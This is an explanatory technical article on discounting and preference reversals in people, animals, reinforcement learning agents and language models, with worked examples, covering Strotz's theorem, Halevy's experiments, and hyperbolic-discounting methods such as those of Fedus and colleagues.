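# Preference reversals and intertemporal choice in reinforcement learning agents and language models

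## Discounting, present bias and what counts as a preference reversal

Intertemporal choice is the choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a payment today or a larger one next month. Most people and animals give a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it, which economists call discounting. *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975) traces this observation to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that future feelings ought to count as much as present ones, after allowing for their uncertainty, but that no human mind works this way.

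Discounting does not by itself make choices inconsistent. But if the weight given to a reward falls at an uneven rate as its delay grows, someone may prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one while both are far away, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. Psychologists and economists call this a preference reversal, and it leads people to abandon plans they made in advance.

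Reinforcement learning agents and large language models might also reverse their preferences. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it numerical reward, and its designers normally build in a discount function. A large language model learns mainly from predicting text. It has no built-in discount function, but it will answer if asked whether it would rather have 10 dollars today or 15 dollars in a month. Most of the vocabulary for judging either kind of system comes from economics.

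### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight that an agent gives a reward received after a delay t, with d(0) = 1. A reward's present value is its size multiplied by this weight. An agent choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one takes the one with the higher present value.

Under exponential discounting, a reward delayed by t steps keeps a fraction d(t) = γ^t of its value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay cuts the value by the same proportion. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward keeps 90% of its value if it comes tomorrow and 81% if it comes the day after. Paul Samuelson introduced this model in 1937, and it is standard in reinforcement learning, partly because it gives learning algorithms convergence guarantees.

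Under hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Value falls steeply at first and slowly later. With k = 0.2 per day, a reward loses half its value in the first five days and takes another ten to halve again. After a year it keeps a little over 1% of its value, whereas an exponential agent that halved the value every five days would have halved it 73 times, leaving practically nothing. One rationale for the hyperbolic shape is that an agent should discount in roughly this way if it is unsure of the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it loses the reward or does not survive to collect it.

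Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or β–δ discounting, is a compromise between these curves. It weights rewards in successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The exponential factor δ applies once per period of delay, while β applies only once, to every reward that is not immediate. A β below 1 represents present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards beyond exponential discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the form in 1968, and David Laibson popularised it in the 1990s. Applied economists like it because it is easy to work with.

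### A million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a stranger who offers 1 million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the offer were instead 1 million in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366 days, many of the same people would wait the extra day.

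A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per day does this. It values a million dollars now at the full amount, but it weights tomorrow's 1.1 million by 1/1.2, which gives about 917,000 dollars, so it takes the million now. Suppose both payments are then delayed by the same amount, so that they stay one day apart.

| Days until the earlier payment | Present value of 1 million | Present value of 1.1 million, one day later | Choice |
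|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 916,667 | smaller-sooner |
| 2 | 714,286 | 687,500 | smaller-sooner |
| 5 | 500,000 | 500,000 | indifferent |
| 10 | 333,333 | 343,750 | larger-later |
| 365 | 13,514 | 14,825 | larger-later |

The choice flips once the earlier payment is more than 5 days away. That wait before the earlier payment is the front-end delay, D. For a smaller amount A, a larger amount B and a gap of g days between them, a little algebra shows that the hyperbolic agent waits for the larger amount whenever

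D > Ag/(B − A) − 1/k.

In the example, the formula gives 10 − 5 = 5 days. An experimenter could easily miss the reversal. If k is below 0.1, the right-hand side is negative and the agent waits at every date. However large k is, the agent waits once the earlier payment is more than 10 days away. A hyperbolic agent reverses its choice only on pairs of rewards whose size and spacing suit its k, so a test that uses other pairs will find no reversals.

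A quasi-hyperbolic agent reverses its preference only when the earlier payment becomes immediate. Suppose β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99 per day. Tomorrow's 1.1 million dollars is worth 1.1 × 0.9 × 0.99 million, or about 980,000 dollars, so the agent chooses the million today. With a front-end delay of a day or more, β applies to both payments and cancels out, and the agent prefers the later payment by a factor of 1.1 × 0.99, or about 1.09. Comparing front-end delays of 1 and 10 days would therefore distinguish the two agents, because only the hyperbolic one changes its choice between them.

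An exponential agent never reverses its preference, because the ratio between the present values of the two payments is 1.1 × γ^(D+1)/γ^D = 1.1γ, which does not depend on the front-end delay D. If γ is above about 0.909, the agent waits for the 1.1 million at every date, and if γ is lower, it takes the million at every date. Even a very impatient exponential agent is consistent, so impatience alone is not evidence of present bias.

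### Strotz's result

Exponential discounting avoids preference reversals, and the economist Robert Strotz proved that no other discount function that depends only on distance from the present does. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and spreads it out to maximise total discounted enjoyment. In the best plan, the last unit consumed on any date adds the same discounted enjoyment as the last unit on any other date.

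When the person later makes a new plan, the discount function is the same but starts from the new date, so its steep early part now covers dates that used to be far off. The old plan is still the best one only if the relative weights of the remaining dates have not changed. Strotz found that for this to hold whenever the person replans, the function must decline at a constant proportional rate, which only functions of the form k^t do. He called this the harmony case. (His k is the γ above, not the k of the hyperbola.)

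For single dated rewards, if d(s + g)/d(s) does not depend on s, then setting s = 0 shows that the ratio equals d(g). So d(s + g) = d(s) × d(g), and a delay of n days must have weight d(1)^n.

The theorem concerns weights that depend on distance from the present, not weights attached to a calendar date. Strotz's example is champagne on the 26th of September, which someone may value highly because the date is close or because it is a birthday. Closeness changes as the day approaches, but the date of the birthday is fixed, so giving it extra weight causes no conflict between earlier and later plans.

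Strotz supposed that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as though they discounted at a constant rate. A person who foresees that their preferences will change, whom later economists call "sophisticated" rather than "naive", can restrict their own future choices or settle for the best plan they will actually carry out.

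### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In the stranger example, someone takes the million today but would wait the extra day if the choice were a year away. Predicting that they will change their mind when the year is up requires an extra assumption. Much of the literature makes this prediction without comment. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) isolates the assumption by separating three properties.

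Stationarity concerns preferences held at one moment. If a person is indifferent between two dated payments, they remain indifferent when both payments move by the same amount of time. Under time invariance, preferences stay the same when the date of judgement and the payments move together, so they depend only on the delay from the moment of choosing. Under time consistency, the ranking stays the same when the date of judgement moves but the payments keep their calendar dates. In the stranger's offer, each property requires a different pair of answers to agree.

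| Property | Answers that must agree |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Asked today: "1 million today or 1.1 million tomorrow?" Asked today: "1 million on day 365 or 1.1 million on day 366?" |
| Time invariance | Asked today: "1 million today or 1.1 million tomorrow?" Asked on day 365: "1 million today or 1.1 million tomorrow?" |
| Time consistency | Asked today: "1 million on day 365 or 1.1 million on day 366?" Asked on day 365: "1 million today or 1.1 million tomorrow?" |

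The table contains only three distinct questions, and each property requires the same answer to a different pair of them. If two of the properties hold, all three answers are the same, so the third property holds too. This is Halevy's proposition.

Both of the stranger's original questions come on the same day, so a person who switches between them has violated stationarity but has not yet shown time inconsistency. If their preferences are time invariant, they will treat "today or tomorrow" on day 365 as they treat it now, take the million, and break their plan. But if they took the money today because they did not trust the stranger, they may be willing to wait one more day after a year in which the promise has held, as they planned. Such a person is non-stationary and time consistent, as is Strotz's birthday drinker. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that time consistency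 has some intuitive appeal as a standard of rational choice, while stationarity has none.

A stationarity test can also miss a reversal. A person may answer "wait" to both of today's questions, and so pass the test, but then be short of cash on day 365 and take the million.

Economists often call a switch between answers given on the same day a static reversal, and a change of mind about the same two payments as time passes a dynamic reversal. Here, "preference reversal" means the dynamic kind, a failure of time consistency. The distinction matters little for an agent that applies one fixed function of delay at every step. Such an agent is time invariant by construction, so in a stable environment a static reversal predicts a dynamic one. That prediction may fail for people, who may not be time invariant, and for systems whose choice rule is unknown.

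Halevy measured how much the distinction matters in people. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between 100 dollars and an amount between 99 and 110 dollars a week later, once with the earlier payment due immediately and once with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again, now with the earlier payment immediate. The measure of impatience was the amount at which a student switched to the later payment. The choices took place in weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip.

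Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 satisfied stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Another 25 were stationary in the first session but later changed their choices, so a one-session test would have wrongly classified them as consistent. A further 15 were non-stationary but kept to their plans, so the same test would have wrongly classified them as inconsistent. Only 12 fit the textbook account, in which preferences are time invariant and non-stationary preferences are therefore inconsistent, and only 3 of those 12 were present-biased. The remaining 24 violated all three properties.

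About 48% of the students were therefore time consistent, or nearly 60% allowing for the one-dollar steps in the lists. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient when the money came close, a share that Halevy could not distinguish statistically from half. A second run with 59 students, who did not know in advance that they would choose again, gave similar results.

The students chose between modest sums with a one-week gap, and lack of cash probably explains some of the changes. Of the 25 who took every immediate payment on one of the 100-dollar lists, only 4 were time invariant. Still, the static test misclassified the time consistency of about a third of the students, the 25 and the 15 together.

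### What people and animals do

The best-known animal evidence comes from *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981), in which six pigeons could peck one key for 2 seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, or another for 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird chose, so choosing the earlier food did not lead to more trials. When D was a hundredth of a second, all six birds chose the smaller, earlier reward. As D grew towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger one, a reversal that no single exponential discount curve can produce.

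When the delay went back to a hundredth of a second, four birds returned to the quick meal and two kept choosing the larger one. The experiment ran for 11 months, so habit or learning may account for those two. The comparison uses choices made weeks apart, so it assumes that the birds' tastes did not change in between.

A related experiment came nearer to a dynamic test. Pigeons that regularly chose a small immediate reward could peck a key earlier in the trial to remove that option. Only three of the ten learned to peck it, and they ignored it when it did not have that effect. Their behavior is hard to explain without some kind of preference reversal, because early in the trial they blocked a reward they would have chosen later.

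The standard evidence for the shape of the discount curve comes from the psychologist James Mazur. His adjusting-delay procedure varies the wait for one reward until the animal is indifferent between it and another, and a series of these indifference points traces out the curve. Fedus and colleagues cite Mazur and Ainslie, among others, for the claim that pigeons, rats, monkeys and humans all discount hyperbolically, but acknowledge that the model's accuracy is disputed.

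The classic example in people comes from the economist Richard Thaler, who suggested in 1981 that some would prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Thaler also asked subjects how much money they would need later to give up 15 dollars now. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports median answers of 30 dollars after three months, 60 after a year and 100 after three years, which imply yearly discount rates of 277%, 139% and about 63%. An exponential discounter would have shown the same rate at every delay.

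A discount rate that falls with delay is consistent with hyperbolic discounting, but also with other explanations. All three of Thaler's waits begin today, so the waits that end furthest in the future are also the longest. The same results would appear without any present bias if people discounted less per month over long intervals than over short ones, whenever the interval starts (subadditive discounting). The same chapter notes that, across published studies, the relationship between the discount factor and the time horizon disappears when studies of a year or less are excluded. That looks more like extra discounting of the near future than like a hyperbola, whose rate keeps falling, but the pooled studies used different methods, so this is weak evidence for either.

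In experiments with money, an immediate payment is certain while a later one depends on the experimenter, so even patient people have a reason to choose the immediate payment. Many experimenters add a short front-end delay to every option to remove this advantage, but that also removes the immediacy that present bias depends on. People can also borrow and save, so their choices about cash may reflect their bank balance more than their patience.

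Some researchers have therefore studied choices about unpleasant work. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people's choices were time-inconsistent for effort but consistent for money. Halevy objected that their subjects made the advance decisions about effort in the laboratory and the later ones online.

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that studies imply. Among the studies that Halevy reviews, one finds diminishing impatience in 17% of subjects and another in 54%, and a study that followed the same people over time found no evidence of hyperbolic discounting. These results suggest that reversals are real and common in some settings, and that the hyperbola is a convenient summary of them but not necessarily the true curve. Anyone who claims that a machine discounts "like a human"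 therefore has to specify the group of people and the experiment used for the comparison.

### The other "preference reversal"

Psychologists also use "preference reversal" for an inconsistency between how people choose and how they set prices, which has nothing to do with time. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many subjects chose the safer gamble but then set a higher selling price for the riskier one. For example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of 10 dollars to a 10% chance of 90 dollars, but ask for more money to sell the second gamble.

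One common explanation for why people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another is that they give more weight to the payoffs when setting a price, because both are in the same units, and more weight to the odds when choosing. Both questions are asked on the same day about the same gambles, so the inconsistency isn't evidence about discounting. In a 2026 experiment, the choices and prices of four language models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest, mostly in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic had seen in people.

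## How a reinforcement learning agent is made to value rewards hyperbolically

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Many agents learn by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes a in s and follows its policy from then on. The usual discount function is exponential and multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the constant γ is the discount factor.

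With that function, Q-values obey a one-step recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γQ(s′, a′)].

Here R is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over random outcomes. The equation lets the agent learn before an episode ends. In temporal-difference learning, the agent compares its estimate of Q(s, a) with R + γQ(s′, a′) after each step and moves the estimate a little towards that target.

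### Why the recursion fails for a hyperbola

With k = 1, hyperbolic discounting gives rewards after 0, 1 and 2 steps weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Suppose the next state has a value of 6. That value could come from a reward of 6 on arrival or a reward of 12 one step later. One step before arrival, the first reward is worth 6/2 = 3 and the second is worth 12/3 = 4, so no rule that uses only the next state's value can be correct in both cases. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 avoids this problem because it values both rewards at 6 on arrival and at 3 one step earlier.

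Multiplying by 1/(1 + k) at every step produces exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, a reward ten steps away would have a weight of 1/1,024, instead of the 1/11 that hyperbolic discounting gives. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) showed this in simulation in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. Their agent discounted hyperbolically when it spent a ten-step wait in a single state. The same rule produced an exponential curve when they divided the wait into ten one-step states.

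Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace the failure to the structure of the discount function. Exponential weights are multiplicative, with d(s + g) = d(s) × d(g) as in Strotz's result, and do not depend on the date. Standard dynamic programming needs both properties. Hyperbolic weights do not depend on the date either, but they are not multiplicative. With k = 1, two one-step delays have a combined weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while a single two-step delay has a weight of 1/3.

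### Where the hyperbola comes from: an unknown hazard rate

The argument in Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) also suggests a way around this problem. Sozou reasons that an agent that maximizes expected reward should multiply a reward at time t by S(t), the probability of surviving until then.

If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the probability S(t) of surviving to time t satisfies dS/dt = −λS, so S(t) = e^(−λt). This is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). For example, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105 per step.

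Now suppose that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and that the agent's belief about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The probability of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

The average is a hyperbola because an agent facing a high hazard rate is likely to die early, so if the agent is still alive after a long time, the rate was probably low. The expected rate given survival to time t is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2 per day, it starts at 0.2, drops to 0.1 after 5 days and reaches 0.04 after 20.

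This argument justifies discounting by 1/(1 + kt) at the start of an episode, but not using the same k at every later step. Surviving T steps is evidence that the hazard is lower, so the agent should then replace k with k/(1 + kT). An agent that keeps using the original k ignores this evidence. With the updated value, the relative weights of all the remaining dates are the same as they were at the start, so the agent keeps to its plan.

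The discount function depends on what the agent believes about the hazard rate. If the agent thinks that every rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Fedus and colleagues extended the argument from single rewards to whole environments, using an environment that draws a hidden hazard rate at the start of each episode and may end the episode at any step. For any fixed policy, the undiscounted value of acting in that environment equals the hyperbolically discounted value of acting in the same environment without the hazard. An engineer could therefore train an agent without the hazard and still prepare it for an unknown hazard rate. The equivalence assumes that the hazard stays constant during an episode and does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that seeks out dangerous places faces a higher hazard than one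 that avoids them.

### One Q-value for each discount factor

Sozou's integral is an average of exponential curves, and an agent can learn exponential values with the ordinary recursion. Fedus and colleagues built their agent on this fact. Their simplest version uses the identity

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ,

which is the school rule that the area under x^n between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), with n = kt. The hyperbolic Q-value of an action is the expected sum of rewards weighted by 1/(1 + kt). Replacing each weight with its integral, and then exchanging the order of the sum and the integral, gives

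Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫₀¹ Q_(γ^k)(s, a) dγ,

where Q_(γ^k) is an ordinary Q-value with discount factor γ^k. The exchange requires finite sums. That is a real restriction, because an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever has an infinite hyperbolic value (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit). Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only episodes with finite values.

They also give a more general form, d(t) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γ^t dγ, where w(γ) is the weight on each exponential curve γ^t. Different choices of w give different discount functions. For the hyperbola, w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1), which is Sozou's belief about λ rewritten in terms of γ = e^(−λ). When k is small, w is concentrated near γ = 1. With k = 0.05, for example, half of the weight lies above γ = 0.966.

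No agent can learn infinitely many Q-values, so Fedus and colleagues choose a finite list of discount factors and approximate the integral by a sum of rectangles, a Riemann sum:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Q_γᵢ(s, a).

In a single neural network, shared layers compute one description of the state, and a small output layer for each discount factor turns that description into Q-values, so adding discount factors takes little extra computation. The agent then compares actions by their combined value across discount factors.

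The size of the error is easy to check by hand. Take k = 1 and a reward three steps away, whose exact weight is 1/4. With k = 1 the function w equals 1 everywhere. Four equal intervals have left edges at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the sum is

0.25 × (0³ + 0.25³ + 0.5³ + 0.75³) = 0.25 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.14.

The approximation therefore loses 44% of the reward's weight, and the loss grows with distance.

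| Delay in steps | Exact weight 1/(1 + t) | Weight from four intervals | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 84% |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.00004 | 99.9% |

At long delays, only the largest discount factor still contributes, so the four-interval agent's discount curve becomes exponential, with γ = 0.75. This can remove the preference reversal. Suppose an agent must choose between 1 million and 1.1 million one step later. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 waits for the larger payment only if the million is more than 9 steps away. The four-interval agent multiplies value by at most 0.75 for each extra step, and 1.1 × 0.75 is less than 1, so it takes the million at every distance.

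Using more discount factors, mostly near 1, reduces the error but can't remove it, because learning tends to become unstable as γ approaches 1. Fedus and colleagues therefore cap γ at a value γ_max. This cap multiplies the weight at delay t by γ_max^t, apart from a constant factor that is the same for all delays. If γ_max is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its proper weight relative to an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. In a small test environment where the agent chose among paths that each ended in a reward, the mean squared error of the path values was 0.002 with γ_max = 0.999, 0.233 with 0.99 and 2.281 with 0.9.

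Fedus and colleagues list ten discount factors, a γ_max of 0.99 and a "hyperbolic exponent" of 0.01 among the settings for their agents on Atari video games. If that exponent is k, the hyperbola keeps at least 1/1.01 ≈ 0.9901 of a reward's value with each added step of delay, while the approximation keeps at most 0.99. The agent would then discount rewards more steeply than the target hyperbola at every delay.

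### The assumption of a fixed policy

The identity that combines the Q-values holds when the same fixed policy is used for every γ. Fedus and colleagues state it that way, but propose learning the separate Q-values with standard Q-learning, whose target uses the best next action according to the current estimates. If each Q-value is trained towards its own best action, the Q-values describe different policies, and their average may not describe any policy.

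Suppose k = 1 and the agent is one step away from a choice between 2 units of reward at once and 5 units two steps later. The position is worth 2/2 = 1 if the agent plans to take the 2 units and 5/4 = 1.25 if it plans to wait. Now suppose the agent learns a separate value estimate for every discount factor. Estimates for discount factors below about 0.63 assume it will take the 2 units, and those for higher discount factors assume it will wait for the 5. The average of these estimates is 1.45, which is more than either plan is worth. An agent that relied on this average would refuse a guaranteed 1.3 units to reach the choice. Once there, it would compare 2 with 5/3 and take the 2 units, which were worth only 1 at the outset.

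The error can only make the average too high, because the value for each discount factor assumes the later actions that are best for that discount factor. The error disappears if the agent has no choices left after its first action. In the path environment the agent makes only one choice, so the small errors measured there are not evidence about the size of this one.

One fix is to update every Q-value using the same next action, the one with the highest combined value. The identity then applies to the policy the agent follows. However, the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies, because the shared action is often not the best one for a particular γ.

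Even with exact values, a policy that maps states to actions cannot always choose the right action, because it ignores how much time has passed since the agent made its plan. In the example, the best plan from the outset is to wait for the 5 units, but the best action for an agent that starts at the choice is to take the 2. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) makes this criticism of Fedus and colleagues, crediting it to Schultheis and colleagues, and argues that hyperbolic discounting requires policies that depend on time.

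### A population of exponential agents

Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed combining many discount factors in 2009, before deep reinforcement learning, as a model of how animals learn. Their simulated animal consists of many "µAgents", each with its own table of state values and its own discount factor, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. After each transition, every µAgent calculates its prediction error and updates its table. The µAgents then vote on the animal's next action.

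On a simulated version of Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure, the population of µAgents produced the straight line of indifference points expected of a hyperbolic discounter. The fit was almost perfect with 200 µAgents, and the results were noisier but similar with as few as 10. Drawing more of the discount factors from near 1 made the population more patient, and drawing more from near 0 made it less patient. A mixture of very patient and very impatient µAgents would give a discount curve that is not hyperbolic.

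Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tested whether the separate tables were necessary. When the µAgents kept different discount factors but shared one table of values, the population discounted hyperbolically across a single long state and exponentially across a chain of short ones. The shared table reduces all the estimates to one number in each state, which loses the information about timing, as in the example where a value of 6 had two meanings. With separate tables, discounting was hyperbolic in both environments.

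The µAgents learn from the transitions that follow the actions they collectively vote for. Their tables therefore estimate the consequences of roughly the same behaviour, which is close to what the fixed-policy identity requires. The construction of Fedus and colleagues adds weights for any k and for other discount functions, and it uses a neural network instead of tables.

### Recursive hyperbolic rules

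Researchers had generally assumed that hyperbolic discounting has no recursive definition, until Alexander and Brown (2010), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Temporal Difference Learning*, offered one. Their rule calculates the value V of a state from the next reward R and the next state's value V′:

V = (R + V′) / (1 + kV′/r̄),

where r̄ is the amount of reward expected in the trial. With k = 1 and a single reward of 12, the value just before the reward is 12. One step earlier it is 12/(1 + 12/12) = 6, then 6/(1 + 6/12) = 4, then 4/(1 + 4/12) = 3. These are the hyperbolic values 12, 12/2, 12/3 and 12/4. The rule works because a low value, compared with the expected reward, indicates that the reward is still far away. In effect r̄ supplies the information that was missing when a value of 6 could mean either of two rewards.

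It supplies the information only when there is one reward to wait for. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) compared four temporal-difference models and found that all except their own µAgents model discounted hyperbolically only across a single transition or in environments without choices. Alexander and Brown's model was one of those three. Alexander and Brown, with Noah Zarr, replied that in unpublished simulations a small change to r̄, making it the reward remaining in the trial, enabled their model to commit in advance to a larger, later reward.

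That reply appeared in Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), *Discounting of reward sequences*, which tested the two approaches on people. If values come from a set of exponential curves, the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its rewards. Under the recursive rule, the rewards in a sequence affect each other's value. Twenty-five participants, nearly all of them students, chose between immediate sums and sequences of three payments of 1,000 dollars, spaced 12 or 60 months apart. The additive model generally fitted their choices better. The money was hypothetical and the data were noisy, but the result went against a rule that two of the three researchers had invented.

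van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, place the rule in a larger family, in which a state's value can be any function of the next reward and the next state's value. They prove that learning converges for some members of the family, for example when the function applied to the next value has a slope between zero and a constant below 1.

They also show that an agent can keep exponential discounting and instead transform the rewards so that it chooses between a fixed immediate reward r and any single later reward exactly as a hyperbolic agent would. The match holds only for choices against an immediate reward. Offered the stranger's 1 million today or 1.1 million tomorrow, with k = 0.2 and r set at a million, the agent takes the million. Moving both payments back a year multiplies both transformed values by the same γ^365, so it still takes the million.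 If r stays fixed, such an agent never reverses its preference.

Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, adapted Alexander and Brown's rule to ordinary control tasks. Multiplying out the rule gives V = R + (1 − kV/r̄)V′, which looks like the Bellman equation with a discount factor that falls as the state's value rises. Kobayashi replaced r̄ with the average reward plus a fraction of the reward's standard deviation. If V and the average reward have opposite signs, the discount factor exceeds 1, so Kobayashi separated rewards from punishments and had the agent learn a positive value function for each.

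The test used two standard simulations with 50 trials per condition. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with a continuous reward and a punishment for failure. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a jointed arm, with a continuous punishment and a reward only for success. The recursive agent did better than an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 in CartPole and worse in Acrobot. A second exponential agent, whose fixed discount factors equalled the recursive agent's averages, did worst in both. Letting the discount factor vary with value seems to have helped, but the experiment did not test whether the resulting values were hyperbolic.

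Kobayashi also noticed that the average discount factors for rewards and punishments differed, and compared this with the sign effect, the tendency of animals and people to discount gains and losses at different rates. But the direction of the difference changed between tasks. In each task, the signal that came continuously had the lower discount factor. Kobayashi explains that a rare event has a larger standard deviation, which raises the factor. This suggests that the asymmetry comes from how the designer delivers the rewards.

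Ko and Huh avoid the recursion by simulating whole future trajectories and improving the policy directly, using the Pontryagin maximum principle, a condition for optimal behaviour from control theory. They report that the method remained accurate and stable on hyperbolic problems with several dimensions, where methods that learn a value function diverged.

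## When an agent with hyperbolic values reverses its own choice

An agent that weights a reward t steps away by the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) can reverse its choice if it always counts t from the present. The formula doesn't specify where the count starts, though, and an agent that keeps counting from the moment it made its plan will keep to that plan.

A corridor ends in a fork. One branch leads to a reward of 10 after 1 step, and the other leads to a reward of 15 after 4 steps. With k = 1, the two rewards are worth 10/(n + 2) and 15/(n + 5) when the agent is n steps before the fork. Ten steps before the fork, the 10 is worth 0.83 and the 15 is worth 1.00. Four steps before it, both are worth 1.67. At the fork, the 10 is worth 5 and the 15 is worth 3.

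### Four agents in the corridor

An exponential agent values the rewards at 10γ^(n+1) and 15γ^(n+4). It prefers the 15 whenever γ³ is more than 2/3, or γ is above about 0.874. This preference doesn't depend on the distance n, so the agent takes the reward it planned to take, which is the 15 if γ = 0.9 and the 10 if γ = 0.8.

A naive hyperbolic agent with a restarting clock plans to take the reward of 15 until it is four steps from the fork. After that it prefers the reward of 10, and takes it on arrival. At every step it makes the best plan by its present values and assumes that it will follow it.

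A sophisticated agent has the same values and the same restarting clock, but predicts its later choices correctly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, express the difference in one recursion. The value of taking action a in state s, as it looks from d steps earlier, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts a′ by evaluating the next state's actions at delay d + 1, as they look from the present. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ by evaluating them at delay 0, as they will look on arrival. Both agents set d = 0 when they actually act.

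Ten steps before the fork, the naive agent therefore compares 10/12 with 15/15 and predicts that it will take the 15, while the sophisticated agent compares 10/2 with 15/5 and predicts that it will take the 10. If the corridor has no exits, both agents end up with the 10. They differ only in the value they assign to the corridor at the start, which is 1.00 for the naive agent and 0.83 for the sophisticated one.

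The fourth agent discounts because it might not survive to collect a reward, and it doesn't know the hazard rate. As the previous section showed, surviving τ steps lowers its k to k/(1 + kτ). After ten steps in the corridor, its k has fallen from 1 to 1/11. At the fork, the 10 is worth 10/(1 + 1/11), or 9.17, and the 15 is worth 15/(1 + 4/11), or 11. The 15 is still worth 1.2 times as much as the 10, as it was at the start, so the agent takes the 15.

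| Agent | Value of the 10 and the 15, ten steps before the fork | Four steps before | At the fork | Reward taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 3.14 and 3.43 | 5.90 and 6.46 | 9.00 and 9.84 | 15 |
| Naive, restarting clock | 0.83 and 1.00 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 5.00 and 3.00 | 10 |
| Sophisticated, restarting clock | 0.83 and 1.00 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 5.00 and 3.00 | 10 |
| Updates its hazard belief | 0.83 and 1.00 | 5.83 and 7.00 | 9.17 and 11.00 | 15 |

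All three hyperbolic agents begin with identical values, but only two reverse. The hazard-updating agent keeps its plan because updating leaves the relative weights of the remaining dates unchanged, whatever its initial belief was. If it knew that the corridor was safe and that the danger began only at the fork, it would learn nothing about the hazard by walking the corridor, but the time spent there would not discount the rewards. It would compare 5 with 3 from the outset, plan to take the 10, and take it.

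An agent whose clock restarts ignores the evidence that its own survival provides about the hazard. If the environment drew a new rate at every step, survival would provide no such evidence, but the right discount function would then be exponential, because the chance of surviving each step would be 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, γ would be 0.5, and the agent would plan from the beginning to take the 10.

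### What the sophisticated agent would pay to bind itself

Suppose a lever in the corridor permanently closes the branch that leads to the 10. Ten steps before the fork, the sophisticated agent expects a value of 1.00 if it pulls the lever and 0.83 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.17 in immediate reward to pull it. Alternatively, it would accept a final reward as small as 12.5 instead of 15, because 12.5 at the same delay is worth 12.5/15 = 0.83.

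A detour would serve the same purpose. If a side passage bypassed the fork but took longer to reach the 15, the agent would accept one or two extra steps and be indifferent at three. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated agents walking to a vegetarian café. The naive agent takes the shortest route and stops at a doughnut shop on the way, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

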